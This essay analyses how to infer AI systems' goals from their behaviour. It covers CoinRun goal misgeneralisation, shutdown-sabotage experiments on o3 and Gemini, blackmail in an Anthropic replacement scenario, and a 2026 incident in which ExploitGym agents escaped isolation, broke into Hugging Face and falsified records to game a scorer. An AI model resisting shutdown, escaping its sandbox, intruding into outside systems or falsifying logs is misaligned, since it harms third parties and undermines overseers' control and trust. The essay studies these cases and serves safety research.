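People have long had a similar dispute about organisations. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". He wanted managers to look at results before official aims. Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer still defended the slogan in an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002).

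Beer was less dogmatic than the slogan sounds. He accepted that the observer attributes the purpose, so two observers can attribute different ones. While waiting for a car repair, he joked that, from a customer's point of view, the manufacturer's system for moving spare parts between garages was a system for not supplying them. The company might think the system's purpose was to avoid tying up money in stock.

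Others use the slogan more strongly. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's effects are exactly what somebody designed it to produce. This is close to a presumption of intent. It can be useful against an institution that keeps excusing the same bad result, but it treats side effects as goals unless somebody tests the assumption.

In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure all of them, not two-thirds. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. He thought people mostly use the slogan to claim that whatever they dislike most about a system is its real purpose.

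Some readers replied that the slogan only means one should suspect a hidden purpose when a system keeps failing and nobody changes it. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that one should consider this, but objected that the slogan makes it sound like the only possibility. The problem might be hard, or rival groups might be pulling the system in different directions. He also argued that one can predict a system's behaviour from its purpose even when the system never achieves that purpose. Iran's intelligence service often fails to keep Israeli agents out, but anyone who knows it is trying to will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages.

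Ward and colleagues' test leads to the same conclusion about the buses as Alexander reached. New York would still run them if the city's carbon emissions were certain to be the same with or without them, but it would have little reason to if all its passengers could get to work another way.

Alexander conceded that it makes sense to speak of the "purpose" of a system that nobody designed and that has no people in it. AI systems fall somewhere between such systems and fully designed ones. Developers choose the training but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so their plans are useful evidence of the system's goal but do not settle it.

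One reader's defence of the slogan comes closest to the formal test. He pointed out that some systems adapt when people resist them and continue towards the same result. Deleting one folder reveals very little about an agent's goal. But if somebody restores the payment records and the agent finds and deletes them again, even though the disk is half empty, there is a much stronger case that it aims to destroy them.

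## Cases in which an AI system's effects were read as its goals

If the deleted payment records were restored, the storage agent's two suspected goals would lead to different actions. Researchers have changed the situations of real AI systems in similar ways, and in several cases the goal that people first inferred from the outcome was wrong or only partly right.

### The coin at the end of the level

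CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching the coin, so the obvious conclusion was that this was its goal.

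The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. During training, the coin had been at the end of the level, so the agent earned the same reward whichever one it was heading for. No amount of success on those levels could have shown which goal it had.

The researchers separately counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck. In many of the other runs, it crossed the level skilfully but missed the coin, so incompetence alone did not explain its failures. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

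Even after researchers move the coin, how often an agent gets it can be misleading evidence of whether the agent was trying to get it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. An agent that keeps heading right will run into many coins by accident, just as a flowerpot pushed into a carnival crowd will usually hit somebody whether or not the tenant is aiming. The small difference between the two agents might only mean that the trained one had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

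An agent's behaviour after it had missed the coin was more informative. An agent trained by a different method went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent whose only goal was to reach the right-hand wall would have had no reason to turn round.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result for the original experiment, but a change to the training removed the problem. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, so that it was no longer always at the wall, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

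*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) includes goal misgeneralisation among a group of training failures that researchers have also seen in language models. It is harder to diagnose in a language model, which learns from so much text and so many tasks that its developers rarely know which things always occurred together. Langosco and colleagues knew exactly which two did, because they had built the levels.

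### Do language models resist being switched off?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Some models changed or disabled the script so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sabotaged the script even after Palisade told them to "allow yourself to be shut down". Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied.

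Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that these results had a simpler explanation than a drive for self-preservation: the models had two conflicting instructions, and it was unclear which took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until there were none left and then submit all its answers, so an early shutdown would make it fail the task. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model responded to the shutdown notice by immediately requesting the next problem.

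| What the researchers told Gemini in advance | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply with it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe you and replace you with a newer model | 100% |

The 7% figure looks worse than it is because Gemini often tried to save its work or submit early, which counted as non-compliance. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

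With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The researchers then removed the conflict by sending the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

This last experiment is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, since the models had already achieved the suspected goal when the shutdown message came. Once they had finished the maths, they stopped resisting, which suggests they had resisted in order to finish it. The threat to wipe the model tested the other explanation, that it valued its own survival. If it did, it should have resisted harder when it faced permanent replacement, but Gemini did not resist at all.

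The models may still have intended to prevent the shutdown. If they disabled the script so that they could finish the problems, keeping the machine running was their means of doing so, as wounding the victim was the robber's means in *Bowen*. The evidence counts only against the stronger claim that they valued survival for its own sake.

Palisade had meanwhile run a follow-up that varied the wording and placement of the instructions. Clearer instructions increased compliance but did not eliminate resistance. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, where it worked less well than theirs. They conceded that neither set of results ruled out a mild preference for self-preservation. Their successful wording told Gemini to keep requesting problems as well as which instruction took priority, so some of the improvement may have come from explaining what compliance involved.

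Gemini may have failed to comply because it took the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle, even if the earlier warning was clear. An exam candidate who has been told to hand in her paper when the invigilator asks does not usually hide it. But the DeepMind researchers found that Gemini's written reasoning often treated the notice as part of a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. If Gemini was treating the notice that way, its behaviour reveals little about how it would respond to a real shutdown.

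A more serious objection is that the DeepMind explanation is not very reassuring. Almost any task is harder to finish once the machine is off, so a capable system could resist shutdown whatever its task. The reply is that developers can prevent this with a clear rule about priorities, whereas such a rule might not work on a system that wanted to survive for its own sake. But developers can write such rules only for conflicts they foresee, and an instruction about shutdown may not stop a system from removing some other obstacle to its task.

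A conflicting task also cannot explain every result. In an Anthropic experiment, language models working for a fictional company learned that it planned to replace them and that an employee was having an affair. Most models still blackmailed the employee when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario.

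Fortune (2026) described newer experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which the model being tested could stop another model from being shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its past interactions with the other model had been good. Google DeepMind had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But Song, one of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not stressed the goal's importance.

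An overemphasised task is therefore a poor explanation of these rescues. The rescues still do not show that Gemini cared about the other model. It had learned from human writing, which is full of stories about loyalty, and might have been continuing a familiar one. Researchers could test this by presenting the same history of good interactions in a less story-like form.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems seem to resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this is enough to predict that future systems will resist even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The most striking figure in Palisade's study came from o3, and the paper argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

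### Lessons from talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that research on AI scheming risks repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes human language in the 1960s and 1970s. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want a system to have.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers could take this as a new phrase for an unfamiliar animal, but she might have been signing separately for the water and the bird, and one example could not show which. Her trainers had raised her like their own child, so they were not the most sceptical observers.

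The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs demanding an orange. Terrace also considered a more mundane explanation for the rest of Nim's signing, that he had learned to keep going until somebody gave him food or tickled him.

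Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some experiments on AI. In one, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and sometimes disabled a mechanism for overseeing it. The researchers called this scheming, but the model might have been following its instructions. A good control would be to repeat the experiment without the emphatic instruction.

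Defenders of this research can reply that one well-documented run is enough to show that a model can disable its oversight. A company deciding whether to release the model needs to know that, even if the instructions were contrived. Summerfield and colleagues allow for this point by distinguishing a model's capability from its propensity, or tendency, to do something. They also say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. An anecdote is still poor evidence of how often a model will do something, or why.

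The comparison with apes is too pessimistic in one way, because the DeepMind researchers could run Gemini a thousand times with a single sentence changed, which Terrace could not do with Nim.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

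Hugging Face could see what the intruders did but had little evidence of why. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events and initially said it had been breached by an autonomous system but did not know which model.

After OpenAI identified the agents as its own, the natural explanation seemed to be that they had been stealing answers. In its first statement, OpenAI said that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym solutions and had looked for secret information to "cheat the evaluation". Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but suggested that they might not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

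In the later *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

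The best evidence for this view is that the agents already knew how to get the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they could not pass that check honestly. Stealing the flags again would not have helped them, but learning how the scorer worked might have let them disguise what they had done.

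This was an accidental version of Ward and colleagues' test. The agents carried on even though they already had the flags they seemed to be trying to steal, so the flags were probably not their target. This does not entirely rule out the theft of answers, because a complete worked solution, unlike a flag alone, might have shown an agent with a solvable task how to pass the check.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help others learn about the scorer. One of the main coordinators hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest in the break-in when other agents found no connection.

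The agents had misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained a flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Because the break-in gained them nothing, an investigator who considered only what they stood to gain could easily have missed the motive.

### How sure were the investigators?

To find out how common the motive was, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

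| Motive that the classification detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures barely distinguish between the two leading explanations. When the classification assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Even these categories can overlap, because an agent might want to read another agent's record to learn about the scorer.

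Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers deserve little weight. They did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

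The sample was also selective. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the main set of transcripts came from those that had used the message board. An agent that decided its task was impossible and stopped would probably not be in the sample. The percentages therefore describe the motives of agents that joined the attack in one hour, not what a typical agent does with an impossible task.

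OpenAI's account only partly agrees with METR's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has the same emphasis. But the first document also states that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases their reasoning about the scorer kept them working on the break-in days after they had found the flag.

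The two accounts would be consistent if some agents first looked for solutions and later turned to the scorer. OpenAI reports that one agent was searching for ExploitGym solutions on 9 July, two days before the main break-in. The agreement is not fully independent confirmation, though, because OpenAI drew partly on the METR investigation, which relied on OpenAI's data.

The investigators were more confident that agents knew they were doing something unintended. In the 10 to 30 transcripts they examined for this, agents often acknowledged it in their reasoning. One wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. So the agents had not simply failed to foresee that they would intrude into somebody else's systems, even if they did so only to pass the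 test.

### What written reasoning can and cannot establish

Investigators can read an AI model's written reasoning, while a jury has no transcript of a defendant's thoughts. But that reasoning can leave out what influenced the model's answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint frequently changed the answer, but the model's reliance on it appeared in the written reasoning only 20–30% of the time.

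If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that is weak evidence that the motive played no part in its decision. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but they could not rule out that their search had missed stronger examples. A stated motive is more convincing if the agent also gives something up to act on it. The agents wrote about needing information on the scorer, and some sacrificed their own tasks to get it. They also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no apparent interest in altering their reasoning.

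Engineers could help settle the question by telling similar agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then seeing whether they still try to break into other systems. If METR is right about the motive, most of the agents should submit the flag and stop. METR's investigators could not run this test on the model behind most of the attack because they had no access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

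OpenAI later ran a different test, which measured how readily a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a released product. The instructions made a great difference, as they did in the shutdown experiments, but this result is less useful for identifying a motive because OpenAI's production instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds whatever it is trying to achieve.

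OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour resembles what happened in the coin experiment. During training, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software copied the original and received a high reward. Agents had separately learned in training to work together through an official channel, and OpenAI believes they generalised from this to unapproved channels. The agents may have carried habits that were rewarded in training into a situation where nobody wanted them. OpenAI could test this explanation by training a similar model without those rewards, much as researchers retrained the CoinRun agent with the coin in different places.

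### Taking precautions without knowing the motive

OpenAI did not need to know whether the agents were after answers or the scorer before it stopped the ExploitGym runs and began isolating its test systems more strictly. Either motive could lead to another break-in, and better isolation would help against both. Palisade's results are also a good reason to keep an off switch out of a model's reach, whether the model wants to survive or only to finish its maths problems. Likewise, the tenant's neighbours could put a net under her balcony without accusing her of trying to hit anybody.

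To correct the behaviour itself, OpenAI has to know what caused it. If the agents' goal was to get the answers, OpenAI could make the answers harder to find. If their concern was the scorer, it could tell them how the scorer works. If the underlying problem was that they kept working on impossible tasks, neither measure would help much, and OpenAI would need to reward agents for recognising such tasks and stopping. OpenAI says it is now training models to do this.

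After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called "significant cost". The break-in alone was a good enough reason to pause, but OpenAI needed to know why the agents did it to work out which changes to the training would make it safe to resume.
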